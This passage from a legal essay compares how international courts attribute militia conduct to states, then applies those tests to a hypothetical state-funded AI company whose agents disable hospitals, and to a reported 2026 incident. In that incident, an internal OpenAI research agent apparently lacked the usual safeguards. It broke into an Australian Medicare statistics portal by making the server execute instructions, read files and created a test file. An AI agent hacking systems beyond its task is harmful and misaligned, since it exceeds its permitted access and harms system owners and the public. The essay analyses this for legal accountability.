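If the judges reach the question of attribution, they could adopt the European Court's finding of complete dependence, or decide that the separatists kept the kind of independence that the Bosnian Serbs had in 1995. If they find such independence, Australia and the Netherlands would have to prove that Russian soldiers fired the missile, or that Russia instructed, directed or effectively controlled the people who did.

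## How the split was contained and what it cost

The split over attribution has not led to the wider conflicts that can follow when two courts disagree about a general rule. Neither court has ordered a government to pay for a militia's crimes after the other cleared it, and other tribunals have not started ignoring the ICJ whenever they dislike its reasoning. Greenwood (2015), who was then an ICJ judge, accepts in *Unity and diversity in international law* that the ICTY deliberately departed from the ICJ's view and that the ICJ deliberately rejected the ICTY's, but he calls this "the only such difference" between them.

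### Why the disagreement did not spread

The usual explanation for the split is that the two courts were answering different questions. Higgins (2007), then the ICJ's president, gave this explanation to foreign ministry lawyers in *Speech by H.E. Judge Rosalyn Higgins*, eight months after the Srebrenica judgment. She said the ICTY had needed to classify a war, whereas the ICJ had to decide whether a state was responsible for particular acts. Greenwood doubts that the classification of the Bosnian war depended on state responsibility. Criminal courts have since used overall control to classify conflicts, which fits Higgins's explanation well.

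It fits the earlier years badly. In 1999 the ICTY's judges insisted that both questions needed the same test. The International Law Commission suggested separating them in 2001, but the ICJ did not do so until 2007. According to Rowe, in *In Search of Lost Crime*, a UN inquiry applied overall control to the acts of armed groups in Darfur. The inquiry's 2005 report shows that nothing confined the test to criminal trials, but it is little evidence that the test was winning independent support, because Antonio Cassese chaired the inquiry.

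The courts also judged different parties and ordered different things, so nobody had to choose which court to obey. The ICTY sent Tadić to prison, and its finding that Yugoslavia had controlled the Bosnian Serb army imposed no duty on Yugoslavia. Tadić was still serving his sentence when the ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, but that ruling did not undermine his convictions.

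A dispute over state immunity shows what can happen otherwise. Italian courts allowed victims of German war crimes in the Second World War to sue Germany, although English judges and the European Court of Human Rights had held that states keep their immunity even when accused of the most serious wrongs. Germany faced judgments against it in Italy, so it sued Italy at the ICJ in 2008 and won in 2012.

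The separation of the parties, unlike that of the two questions, existed from the beginning. It explains why the disagreement over control never became an emergency, but not why most later courts chose the ICJ's test when deciding whether a state was responsible.

The Commission's articles helped contain the split. In a later speech, which the ICJ published, Higgins remarked on how many of the Court's recent cases had referred to the Commission's work. Investment tribunals and the European Court of Human Rights also use the articles, so lawyers in very different fields start from the same categories. But Article 8 doesn't specify how much control is required, so the *Bayindir* arbitrators could cite it while loosening the test. The commentary is stricter, but it draws largely on *Nicaragua*, so the articles mostly helped spread the ICJ's own test to other courts.

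The ICJ also has unusual authority on general international law, because it hears disputes between states on any subject they agree to bring. The European Court of Human Rights called the ICJ's ruling on Germany's immunity "authoritative as regards the content of customary international law". It had taken similar care earlier, in *Catan*, by saying that its own test for jurisdiction had never been the same as the test for state responsibility.

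The ICJ's standing did not, however, deter the ICTY from rejecting its test in 1999, or from doing so again in 2001 when defence lawyers asked it to reconsider. Schabas, in *Fragmentation or Stabilization?*, finds that the UN tribunal for Rwanda almost never referred to the ICJ's case law and apparently never mentioned the 2007 judgment, although the tribunal dealt mainly with genocide. The ICJ's views seem to carry the most weight with judges looking for a general rule outside their own field, and less with judges who already have plenty of their own decisions to cite.

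Finally, the ICTY was temporary. Rowe, drawing on work by the legal scholar Philippa Webb, suggests that temporary tribunals can experiment more freely because they have less need to take a long-term view. The ICJ depends on states to bring it cases and comply with its rulings, and on other UN bodies to fund it and elect its judges. It might lose governments' cooperation if it adopted a doctrine that held them responsible for more conduct.

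The ICTY's temporary status could help explain why it broke with the ICJ, but it is a weaker explanation for why the break did not spread. The Rwanda tribunal was also temporary and started no comparable dispute. Overall control also survived the ICTY's closure in 2017 because the permanent International Criminal Court had already adopted it. The ICTY's narrow mandate probably mattered more. The tribunal could not hear a claim against Serbia, so it could never apply its theory of state responsibility to a state.

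Of these factors, the separation of the parties probably did the most to prevent harm before 2007. The ICJ's standing, with the Commission's help, was then the most important factor in settling which test would govern state responsibility.

### Where the courts agreed: the facts and the meaning of genocide

The judgment that rejected the ICTY's test relied on the ICTY for much else. Bosnia and Serbia both used ICTY records. Serbia at first challenged the tribunal's reliability and neutrality, but by the hearings its representative was basing Serbia's case mainly on the tribunal's judgments.

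The International Court of Justice weighed each kind of ICTY document by how thoroughly its contents had been tested. It gave no weight to a genocide charge in an indictment, which was only a prosecutor's allegation, although a decision to leave genocide out might be significant. It also gave no weight to a ruling that a defendant had a case to answer, because the defendant could still be acquitted. For example, the ICTY let the genocide charge against Momčilo Krajišnik, a Bosnian Serb politician, go ahead in August 2005 and acquitted him of it in September 2006.

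The Court, however, treated findings of fact made after a full trial as "highly persuasive" unless the appeal judges had overturned them, because the lawyers had cross-examined the witnesses and the tribunal could require states to produce evidence. It gave some weight to judgments that followed a guilty plea.

The Court then largely followed the ICTY on what genocide means. The leading case concerned Radislav Krstić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps responsible for the Srebrenica area. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". About 40,000 Muslims lived or had taken refuge in Srebrenica, a small percentage of all Bosnian Muslims, so the judges had to decide whether this was a large enough part of the group.

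The ICTY's appeal judges held in 2004 that the targeted part of a group must be substantial. They started with its size, but also considered its prominence within the group and how much territory the killers could reach. The ICJ considered the same factors, though it put more emphasis on substantiality, and saw no reason to disagree about Srebrenica. It also agreed with a 2006 ICTY ruling that the victims must share a positive identity. Bosnia could therefore claim genocide against Bosnian Muslims as a group, but not against "non-Serbs".

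The ICJ was more specific than the tribunal about who committed the genocide. *The Missing Link*, an analysis of the 2007 judgment by the news agency SENSE, notes that the *Krstić* appeal judges had attributed the genocide to "Bosnian Serb forces", whereas the ICJ identified the Bosnian Serb army, under its main staff.

Agreement between the courts did not always help Bosnia. The ICJ accepted the ICTY's view that the intent to destroy Srebrenica's Muslims was not established until about 12 or 13 July 1995, after the town had fallen. This left very little time for Belgrade to learn of the plan, and Bosnia's complicity claim failed because Bosnia could not prove that Belgrade knew. The ICJ also observed that the ICTY had not found genocidal intent in any of its detention camp cases.

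Other courts were less uniform. The European Court of Human Rights was the first international court to consider the 2007 judgment, in the case of Nikola Jorgić, whose trial in Düsseldorf had already featured in the argument over control. The German courts had convicted him of genocide for taking part in ethnic cleansing. They held that intent to destroy a group did not have to mean intent to destroy it physically or biologically. Jorgić argued at Strasbourg that he could not have foreseen such a broad reading of the law.

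Schabas reports that the European judges acknowledged the narrower reading of genocide in the ICTY's case law but upheld Jorgić's conviction under the wider German one. The ICTY and the ICJ had both ruled after Jorgić committed his crimes, so he could not have relied on their interpretation at the time. The European Court had to decide only whether the German reading was foreseeable, not which reading was correct, so both definitions survived.

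The ICJ moved closer to the criminal courts on proof of genocidal intent in *Croatia v. Serbia* in 2015. In 2007 it had said that a pattern of crimes proves genocidal intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". That sounded almost impossible to satisfy, since somebody can nearly always imagine another motive. In 2015 the Court explained that genocidal intent had to be the only inference a judge could reasonably draw, which is how the ICTY put it. Croatia still could not meet this requirement, and its claim failed.

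### Why the courts split over control but not over genocide

One obvious difference is that the courts shared a definition of genocide. The ICTY's statute copied it word for word from the Genocide Convention, so both courts were interpreting the same text. But no treaty defined how much control makes a militia's acts attributable to a state. The Commission's articles were still a draft in 1999, and the word "control" would not have settled the question anyway.

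A shared text helps courts agree, but they have also agreed without a precise one. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives states little guidance on where to draw a maritime boundary beyond requiring an equitable solution, and it lets them choose between several courts. Greenwood counts eighteen boundary rulings after 1982, eleven from the ICJ, six from arbitrators and one from the law of the sea tribunal, and finds their approach remarkably consistent, although some lawyers had expected the results to diverge. Judges in one forum cited rulings from the others. The immunity cases also ended in broad agreement, although no general treaty answered the question and the European Court had first decided it by nine votes to eight.

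In the boundary cases, every court had to draw a line between two states, and arbitrators and permanent judges didn't need different methods to do so. Courts dealing with genocide also had largely the same task. A criminal court and the ICJ both had to ask whether the killers at Srebrenica meant to destroy a protected group, even though only the criminal court could punish them. If the two courts had disagreed, they would have contradicted each other on whether the massacre was genocide.

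Control was different because the ICTY had a reason to want a looser test. Under the trial judges' strict approach, the rules on grave breaches did not protect the people of Prijedor after 19 May 1992. The ICJ had no such concern, and was deciding whether to condemn a state. It also had its own earlier judgment on control to defend. On genocide, the ICTY had already done most of the work, and the ICJ could adopt its conclusions without retreating from an earlier position.

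Webb's comparative work supports an explanation of this kind. *The ICJ and Other Courts and Tribunals* (2023) names three influences on whether the ICJ and other courts converge: the identity of the court, the substance of the law and the court's procedures. One of the chapter's case studies is how courts infer genocidal intent. The influence of procedure is clear in 2007, when the ICJ had the tribunal's tested evidence and no comparable record of its own. But evidence cannot settle how much control the law should require, so the ICJ had much less reason to follow the tribunal on attribution, however careful its trials were.

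These headings are broad enough to fit almost any outcome, so they are more useful for explaining a split afterwards than for predicting one. The most useful detail here is that the ICTY needed a test for a purpose the ICJ did not share. Its judges could have designed a test for that purpose alone, as Shahabuddeen nearly did. Instead, they presented their test as the general law of state responsibility, which turned a difference in purpose into a conflict.

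### What it cost

For seven and a half years after *Tadić*, a government that supported rebels abroad could not be sure which test the ICJ would apply to it. The Court could have removed some of the doubt when it decided the Congo's case against Uganda in 2005, but it applied its own effective control test without mentioning overall control. Some uncertainty remained after the 2007 judgment, since an investor can still cite *Bayindir* and the Red Cross still argues for overall control in wartime.

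Lawyers disagreed about how far the courts' positions differed. The Commission's study group on fragmentation described the ICTY as seeking to replace effective control altogether. *The Responsibility of Outside Powers for Acts of Secessionist Entities* rejects that description, because the ICTY still required specific instructions for individuals and loose groups. The article also criticises the Commission for discussing overall control under Article 8. It argues that the ICTY was deciding whether a whole army was in practice a state organ, so overall control should be compared with complete dependence.

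The effects of this confusion outside courtrooms are hard to judge. A government deciding whether to arm a militia probably worries more about retaliation, sanctions and exposure than about the legal test in paragraph 115 of *Nicaragua*. The clearest harm was in litigation, where both sides had to argue over the test as well as the facts.

The gap for states that act through proxies is more serious, but it comes from the strict test rather than the split. Even if the ICTY had never mentioned state responsibility, a government could have financed, armed and advised a militia without being legally responsible for the militia's murders. *Tadić* arguably made this gap harder to defend, because it gave critics a worked-out alternative.

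On 27 February 2007, the day after the judgment, 10,000 victims demonstrated in Sarajevo to express their disillusionment, according to Cernic (2007), in *Case concerning the application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*. The Court had ruled that Serbia failed to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not find that Serbia had committed it, and it awarded no compensation. Bosnia's claim for compensation failed because it had not shown that Serbia could have stopped the killings. Bosnia would not have had to show this if the Court had attributed the killings to Serbia.

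The complicity claim failed over what Belgrade knew, not how much it controlled, so SENSE was probably wrong to write that Serbia would have been guilty of complicity if the ICJ had accepted the *Tadić* finding. A looser test of control could have helped Bosnia only to show that the massacre was Serbia's own act, and the *Tadić* finding covered only 1992.

SENSE also thought the case had come too early for Bosnia, because the ICTY had not yet tried Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff. Prosecutors alleged that Yugoslav officers had helped plan the attack on Srebrenica, and that on 13 July 1995 Perišić ordered 30 officers to report to the Bosnian Serb main staff. SENSE called such evidence the possible "missing link". The trial judges convicted Perišić in 2011 of aiding crimes in Bosnia, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2013.

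Even proof of those allegations might not have met the ICJ's test. Help with planning the attack would be evidence of overall control, but the ICJ required a link to the executions. In 2017, shortly before the ten-year deadline, the lawyer who had represented Bosnia asked the Court to revise its judgment. The Court did not consider the request because Bosnia's divided presidency had not decided to make it.

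### Should the ICJ change its test?

Rowe thinks the ICJ should adopt overall control, but only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, for example when a state-owned company breaks a contract, the Court would keep its present test. He points out that the number of internal armed conflicts more than doubled between 2001 and 2016, and that armed groups rather than states now commit many of the worst atrocities. Prosecuting individual members of these groups does not hold the government behind them responsible.

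He repeats the ICTY's point about organised groups and adds a practical argument. A government that expects its proxies to commit crimes will keep its contacts with them vague and hidden, and specific instructions are the hardest thing to prove. Evidence of general support and guidance is easier to find. He argues that governments would be warier of using proxies if they knew that such support and guidance could make them responsible.

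The point about evidence is a good one, especially after the ICJ declined to order Serbia to produce its blacked-out documents. But overall control does not remove the difficulty, because a claimant must still prove more than aid. In *Lubanga* the judges found that Rwanda had supplied Lubanga's group with weapons and training, but that there was too little evidence of overall control. One of Rowe's examples concerns a different problem. In 2014 Russia sent unmarked troops to Ukraine and initially described them as local self-defence units. If the men were Russian soldiers, Russia was responsible for them under any test, and the only difficulty was proving who they were.

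His argument about deterrence is less certain. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Sudan's claim against the United Arab Emirates ended on that point before anyone argued about control. A looser test could also make the militia harder to restrain. Since overall control requires a part in organising or planning, a cautious government might keep sending weapons but withdraw its advisers, leaving the militia just as well armed with fewer people to restrain it.

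The overall control test is meant to hold governments responsible for proxy wars, but it might also help turn them into direct wars between states, a danger Rowe does not discuss. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua* that sending armed bands across a border can amount to such an attack, but supplying rebels with weapons does not. If overall control made every raid by a militia the act of its foreign backer, the victim state could more easily claim a right to strike the backer's own forces.

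*Armed Activities* shows how attribution can affect a claim of self-defence. Uganda argued that it had invaded the Congo in self-defence because rebels based there had attacked it. The ICJ rejected this, partly because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo. The evidence of Congolese involvement was thin, so Uganda might well have lost under overall control too. But a government with better evidence that its neighbour had helped plan a rebel campaign would have had a stronger case under that test.

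This objection is not decisive, because a raid must still be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. The Court could also keep a strict test for self-defence while loosening the one for compensation, but it would then have to explain why a militia acts for a foreign state for one purpose and not the other. Any proposal to extend overall control needs to answer the objection. Limiting the change to armed conflict does not answer it, because the danger arises in armed conflict.

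### Damage, or ordinary disagreement

Gilbert Guillaume, the ICJ president who criticised *Tadić* in 2000, feared that conflicting judgments would damage international law as a whole. Webb raises a similar concern in her book comparing the ICJ, the ICTY, the Rwanda tribunal and the International Criminal Court. According to the bookseller Wildy, she argues that contradictory rulings harm the legal system because courts need to be coherent to keep the international community's confidence.

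Higgins was much calmer, telling the ministries' lawyers that the differences over control were understandable in context and "hardly constitute a drama". She thought courts could best avoid fragmentation by talking regularly and exchanging information, and that the ICJ had an especially advanced programme of cooperation with the ICTY. Bruno Simma, a German judge who voted with the majority on attribution in 2007, had taken a favourable view in a 2004 essay titled *Fragmentation in a Positive Light*. Martti Koskenniemi, who led the Commission's study, had earlier suggested that the ICJ's presidents were alarmed partly because they worried about their own court's position.

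By the 2010s the calmer view had become common. Peters (2017), in *The refinement of international law*, describes the new attitude of international courts as a "spirit of systemic harmonization", a phrase she takes from the European Court of Human Rights. The publisher's description of *A farewell to fragmentation*, the volume containing Greenwood's chapter, goes further and says that convergence far exceeds fragmentation. Greenwood compares the earlier fears to the panic of people who expected the world to end in the year 1000. He recalls that the ICJ had a single case on its list in 1977, when there was no international criminal court and very little investment arbitration. Having more courts leads to more disagreements, but it also creates many more chances to enforce the law.

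Guillaume's broader fear has not come true so far. Courts did not generally follow the ICTY's example, and even on attribution they found a tolerable way to use both tests. Leiden Law Blog's *Is fragmentation an issue or an exception* also treats the conflict as an exception in relations between the two courts, and as an example of what happens when a tribunal "meddles with settled ICJ jurisprudence". That phrase is too generous to the ICJ, because in 1999 its test rested on one judgment that cited no practice, and another court had good reason to question it.

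Dialogue did not resolve the disagreement, though Higgins's account might suggest it did. The ICTY never withdrew its claim about state responsibility, and the ICJ answered that claim without examining most of the precedents behind it. Still, the conflict was useful because it led the ICJ to state clearly that complete dependence and effective control are separate tests, and that classifying a war need not settle who is responsible for the crimes committed in it. Judges and governments had waited more than twenty years for the first clarification.

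## A state-backed AI company and its agents under both tests

Courts developed these tests for armies and militias, but an AI treaty could require courts to apply them to a company. Suppose a treaty forbids states from releasing AI agents that attack critical infrastructure. State A pays for the computing power of a private company on its territory, and some of its officials sit on the company's planning committee. The company's agents break into hospital networks in State B and disable them. Investigators trace the attack to the company but find no order from State A.

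State B has to show that the agents' conduct was the company's, and that the company's conduct was State A's. The Hague tests were made for the second link, between the company and State A, so it is easiest to start there and assume for now that the agents' conduct was the company's.

### The company's links to State A

State B would first look at whether the company is officially an organ of State A. A company with its own managers and legal personality is not normally a state organ, even if the government owns it, and State A only funds this one. The case would be much easier if State A's military cyber command had run the agents. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the command is itself an organ, so State B would not have to prove control over the particular attack.

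The officials on the planning committee are also organs of State A, so what they do there for the government is State A's own conduct. State A is therefore responsible for their advice and votes, but not for everything the company does afterwards.

Under Article 5 of the ILC's articles, State A would be responsible if its law had given the company governmental authority and the company was using that authority. Paying for computers does not confer public powers. State B would need to point to something like a statute that lets the company defend government networks and disable hostile servers. If the agents hit the hospitals in the course of that work, State A would be responsible even if the company had exceeded its powers.

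Complete dependence requires that the company be separate from the government in name only. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a report by Chinese and European lawyers, gives the hypothetical example of a state that forms a team from government bodies and a private cybersecurity company to manage an emergency. If the state keeps full authority over what the team does, the team could count as a state organ even if national law does not recognise it.

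State A's company is further from the government than that. It may have other investors and customers, and it might be able to rent computers elsewhere if the funding stopped. The ICJ gave weight to the fact that the contras survived after Congress cut off military aid, and that the Bosnian Serbs had disagreed with Belgrade. A company that had once refused a government request would have similar evidence of independence.

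Under the effective control test, State B must link State A to the operation that disabled the hospitals. Funding and general planning were not enough in *Nicaragua*, so State B loses unless the committee's records show that officials directed it.

Under overall control, State B has a good case. State A finances the company, and State A's officials help plan the company's work. If the test applies to companies, and the committee plans what the agents do, the attack is State A's act even though nobody ordered it.

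### What would change the result

The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | ICJ's approach | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not State A's act | Probably State A's act, if the test covers companies |
| The officials leave the committee but the funding continues | Not State A's act | Not State A's act |
| The committee discusses only budgets and hiring | Not State A's act | Probably not State A's act |
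| The officials forbid attacks on hospitals | Not State A's act | Still probably State A's act |
| The officials direct a campaign against State B's networks without mentioning hospitals | Probably State A's act | State A's act |
| The government takes all the company's important decisions, and the company cannot operate without it | State A's act, through complete dependence | State A's act |
| State A publicly adopts the attack as its own | State A's act, under Article 11 of the ILC's articles | State A's act, under the same rule |

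The result in the campaign row depends on what counts as the operation. If State A directed a campaign against State B's networks, and the agents disabled hospital systems among others, the damage looks like an integral part of the campaign. State A would reply that it directed an attack on, say, government ministries, and that the agents spread to the hospitals by themselves. The ICJ's narrow view of the operation at Srebrenica would favour State A.

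The wording of the treaty might help State B. The treaty forbids releasing the agents, so State B could argue that it only has to connect State A to the decision to release them. If the officials directed the company to release agents that they knew would attack hospitals, that should meet even the strict test. If they approved the company's own plan, the dispute over General Musharraf's clearance in *Bayindir* would arise again, because permission is not obviously an instruction.

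Overall control has an awkward result when the officials forbid attacks on hospitals. State A is responsible even though it tried to prevent the harm, but it would not have been responsible if it had withdrawn its officials and kept paying. With an AI company, those officials might be there to check that its systems are safe. An inspector who only reviews a company's operations does not plan them, but one who tells the company to delay one release and change another comes closer to doing so. Governments might avoid supervising AI companies if supervision could later count as control.

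State B's chances also depend on access to records. People who run AI agents usually give them written tasks, and the system can log what the agents do. These records could show who set the task far more clearly than witnesses could show what Belgrade told Mladić. But the company and State A would have the records, and State A, like Serbia, might not have to hand them over.

### Companies, militias and hackers

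The judges in *Tadić* applied the overall control test only to organised, hierarchical groups. Many companies fit that description better than a militia does, because they have managers, contracts and payrolls, and can dismiss employees who disobey.

The ICTY's test is hard to apply to a company because it concerns a state's part in organising, coordinating or planning a group's *military* activity. If a court replaced "military" with "commercial", a government that owned a company and helped to set its strategy might be responsible for every contract the company broke. The arbitrators in *Ortiz v. Algeria* avoided this by requiring a link to the acts in dispute.

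A company can still be an armed group, though, as private military companies can be. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on PMSCs* (2025) analyses them under the ILC's articles. A company that ran offensive cyber campaigns with State A's help would be close to what the ICTY's judges had in mind, unlike a commercial laboratory whose agents strayed from an unrelated task. The case for overall control therefore depends less on how the company is organised than on what State A's officials were helping it plan.

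Lawyers have already debated similar questions about hackers. Chen and colleagues mention hacker collectives that share a government's ideology and "cyber militias" that a government tolerates. Even the ICTY's looser overall control test may not be enough to attribute either group's conduct to the state, because tolerating a group is not controlling it and the ICTY did not apply the test to loosely organized groups. An AI company fits the test better than many hacker groups do, and it is easier to find.

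Identifying the attacker is a separate problem from choosing a test. Chen and colleagues distinguish technical attribution, which traces an operation's origin and methods, from political attribution, in which a government publicly blames someone. Neither makes a state legally responsible. AI may make technical attribution harder. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, notes that a cyberattack on protected infrastructure may not show that an AI agent was involved, let alone whose agent it was.

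A state may escape accountability even when other governments confidently accuse it. The NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Nayak and colleagues note that no state has been held accountable. If the accusation was right, a state organ carried out the attack, so attribution required no control test and a looser one would not have helped.

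### Is an AI agent a person or a tool?

It is less clear how the law connects the agents to the company, or to State A if its officials run them. Article 8 of the ILC's articles covers a "person or group of persons". The commentary on Article 2 adds that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". An AI agent is not a person under either text.

Some scholars conclude that current law cannot treat AI agents as acting for a state. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the legal scholar Haataja for the opposite view. Articles 4 and 5 refer to "entities", and so does the commentary on Article 8, though Article 8 itself does not. The paper also stresses the word "some" in the commentary on Article 2. A person who configures an agent, gives it a task and starts it has supplied some human action, even if the agent does the rest.

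Nayak and colleagues think autonomy makes no difference to state responsibility, because neither Article 4 nor Article 8 depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. But Chen and colleagues warn that systems operating with little human intervention may obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

The simplest answer is to treat the agent as a tool and its use as the conduct of whoever runs it. The ICJ attributed the mining of Nicaragua's ports to the United States through the people who laid the mines, without treating the mines themselves as actors. Unlike a mine, an AI agent can choose its own target, but somebody still gave it a task, computing power and access to a network.

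On this view the company cannot defend itself by saying that its agents disobeyed, but it might still say that nobody could have foreseen the attack. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that attribution under the ILC's articles does not depend on causation or on anyone's state of mind. But a particular prohibition may require either. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes legal causation as a link between conduct and harm that is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The company could hardly call the damage unforeseeable if it had given its agents access to hospital networks. It might have a better argument if an agent had escaped from a test, unless the treaty forbade every release regardless of fault.

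Treating agents as persons under Article 8 would have larger consequences. If State A had given the agents lawful instructions, a court would have to decide whether the attack was incidental to their task or clearly went beyond it, as it would if human guards tortured a trespasser. State B could also try to connect the agents directly to State A without proving anything about the company.

State B might want to use two arguments from *Treaty-Following AI*. The paper argues that an agent deployed by a state can be completely dependent on that state, because it cannot run without the state's computing resources. It also argues that the state has effective control, because it prompts the agent and can stop it. The second argument relies on the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which lists the ability to order an operation to stop as a sign of effective control.

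The article considers only agents that states deploy. The theory is mostly harmless there because treating the agent as the state's tool gives the same result. Extending it to State A, which pays for the computers but does not run the agents, would be a mistake. In *Nicaragua*, an unused power to cut off supplies did not count as control. If an unused off switch were enough, a government could be responsible for every agent in any data centre it had the legal power to close.

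States could settle attribution in the treaty itself. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests attributing the actions of any AI system to the party under whose "jurisdiction or control" it is deployed. That would cover private companies throughout a state's territory, so State B would no longer need either Hague test. Governments with large AI industries would probably refuse to sign.

Nayak and colleagues propose a narrower clause that would make a state responsible for an autonomous cyber system it authorises, even if no human chose the target. The state would have a defence if the system had scored well enough on human control and then acted outside its programmed parameters. This defence could be more generous to states than the general rule, under which a state is responsible even when its officer exceeds orders. The clause might not help State B, because State A would deny having authorised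 anything.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

A real incident shows how little of this evidence may exist. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

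Without a password, the agent made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials, deleted data or kept access to the system.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the message. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's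 department, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

OpenAI is an American company, so the United States is the obvious state to link to the breach. No published account suggests that American officials set the task, chose the portal or knew about the run. OpenAI is not a state organ, and researching medical spending for its own purposes is not an exercise of governmental authority. There is also no sign that the company is merely an instrument of the American government.

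To meet the effective control test, Australia would need evidence that American officials had instructed OpenAI to enter the portal or had directed the operation in which the agent entered it. A government contract to research medical spending would probably not be enough. Such research is lawful, and a court would have to decide whether hacking a server was incidental to it or clearly beyond it.

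Under the overall control test, Australia would have to show that the United States both supported OpenAI and helped to organise or plan its agents' operations, but not that it gave an order to enter the portal. General contracts or subsidies would show only support. Australia would also have to persuade a court that a test for armed groups covers a company doing research. On the known facts, the breach is not attributable to the United States under either test.

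It might not have broken the imagined treaty either. The agent read files but did not disable anything. OpenAI had not released the agent to the public, although it could reach the internet. A treaty that bans the "release" of dangerous agents would need to specify whether the ban covers an agent that gets out during a company's own tests.

### What a duty to prevent would add

Under a duty to prevent, the question would be what the American authorities did about OpenAI, rather than whether they controlled it. A company's home government can regulate its testing, require it to isolate dangerous systems and make it report incidents quickly. Belgrade influenced the Bosnian Serbs through politics and supplies, but the United States can make laws that bind OpenAI.

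It is less certain whether such a duty already exists for AI agents. Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory, and that this covers malfunctions as well as misuse. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, also says that governments must prevent cross-border harm, and that international law does not directly bind companies. In 2007 the ICJ left open whether states have a general duty of this kind, but its 2025 opinion on companies' emissions gives some support for one.

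It is also unclear whether the duty covers harm such as the theft of a file. The ILC's work on hazardous activities deals with harm caused "through their physical consequences", which does not easily describe such a theft. But *Treaty-Following AI* reports a finding by the scholar Talita Dias that most states that have addressed the question think the duty applies online as well as offline.

Australia would still have a weak claim over the portal. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said only aggregated statistics were involved, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Australia would also have to show that American authorities knew, or should have known, of a serious risk and neglected reasonable precautions. That will be easier to show next time because, according to the Australian review,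 such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now", and OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable ones elsewhere.

Australia's response has focused on companies. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations, which include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed deadlines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), they also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such rules could hold OpenAI accountable for poor precautions but would not make the United States responsible for failing to supervise the company properly.

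The disabled hospitals would make a much stronger case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must take precautions against AI threats to life whether public or private bodies control the AI's design. But that argument comes from human rights law, so State A could answer that patients in State B were outside its jurisdiction. A duty owed to State B itself would avoid that objection.

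State A's officials sat on the company's planning committee, so they were likely to learn of the danger, and its funding gave it a way to intervene. These links do not meet the effective control test, but they could prove a breach of a duty to prevent. They might also help State B win compensation, which Bosnia failed to do because it could not prove that action by Serbia would have worked. If the agents depended on computers State A was paying for, and State A could have shut them down in time, State B might show that the hospitals would have kept running.

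## How tribunals could divide over an AI red line

The hospital example assumed a treaty that forbids states from releasing dangerous AI agents. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists. The main AI prohibitions that bind more than one country are the European Union's. Two international texts with wider membership contain no prohibitions.

### The prohibitions that exist

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain practices, including most uses of AI to read workers' emotions. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. This took the list from eight practices to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The additions took effect on 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of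 the AI Act* (2026).

National authorities enforce Article 5 and can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. If a national court is unsure what the article means, it can ask the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose answer binds courts in all 27 member states. Even so, the EU's lawmakers used the preamble to the July regulation to ask authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

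The Council of Europe (2024), the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the convention itself bans no use of AI. Its explanatory report confirms that each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible and whether to ban them. The convention does not cover national defence.

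A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, can recommend how to interpret the convention. Governments should take its recommendations into account in good faith but do not have to follow them. Under Article 29, parties that disagree must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, so the convention gives neither of them a right to take the other to court.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Only the EU had ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under a different treaty, but it could use the AI convention for guidance. An academic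 article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's principles can help to interpret human rights standards.

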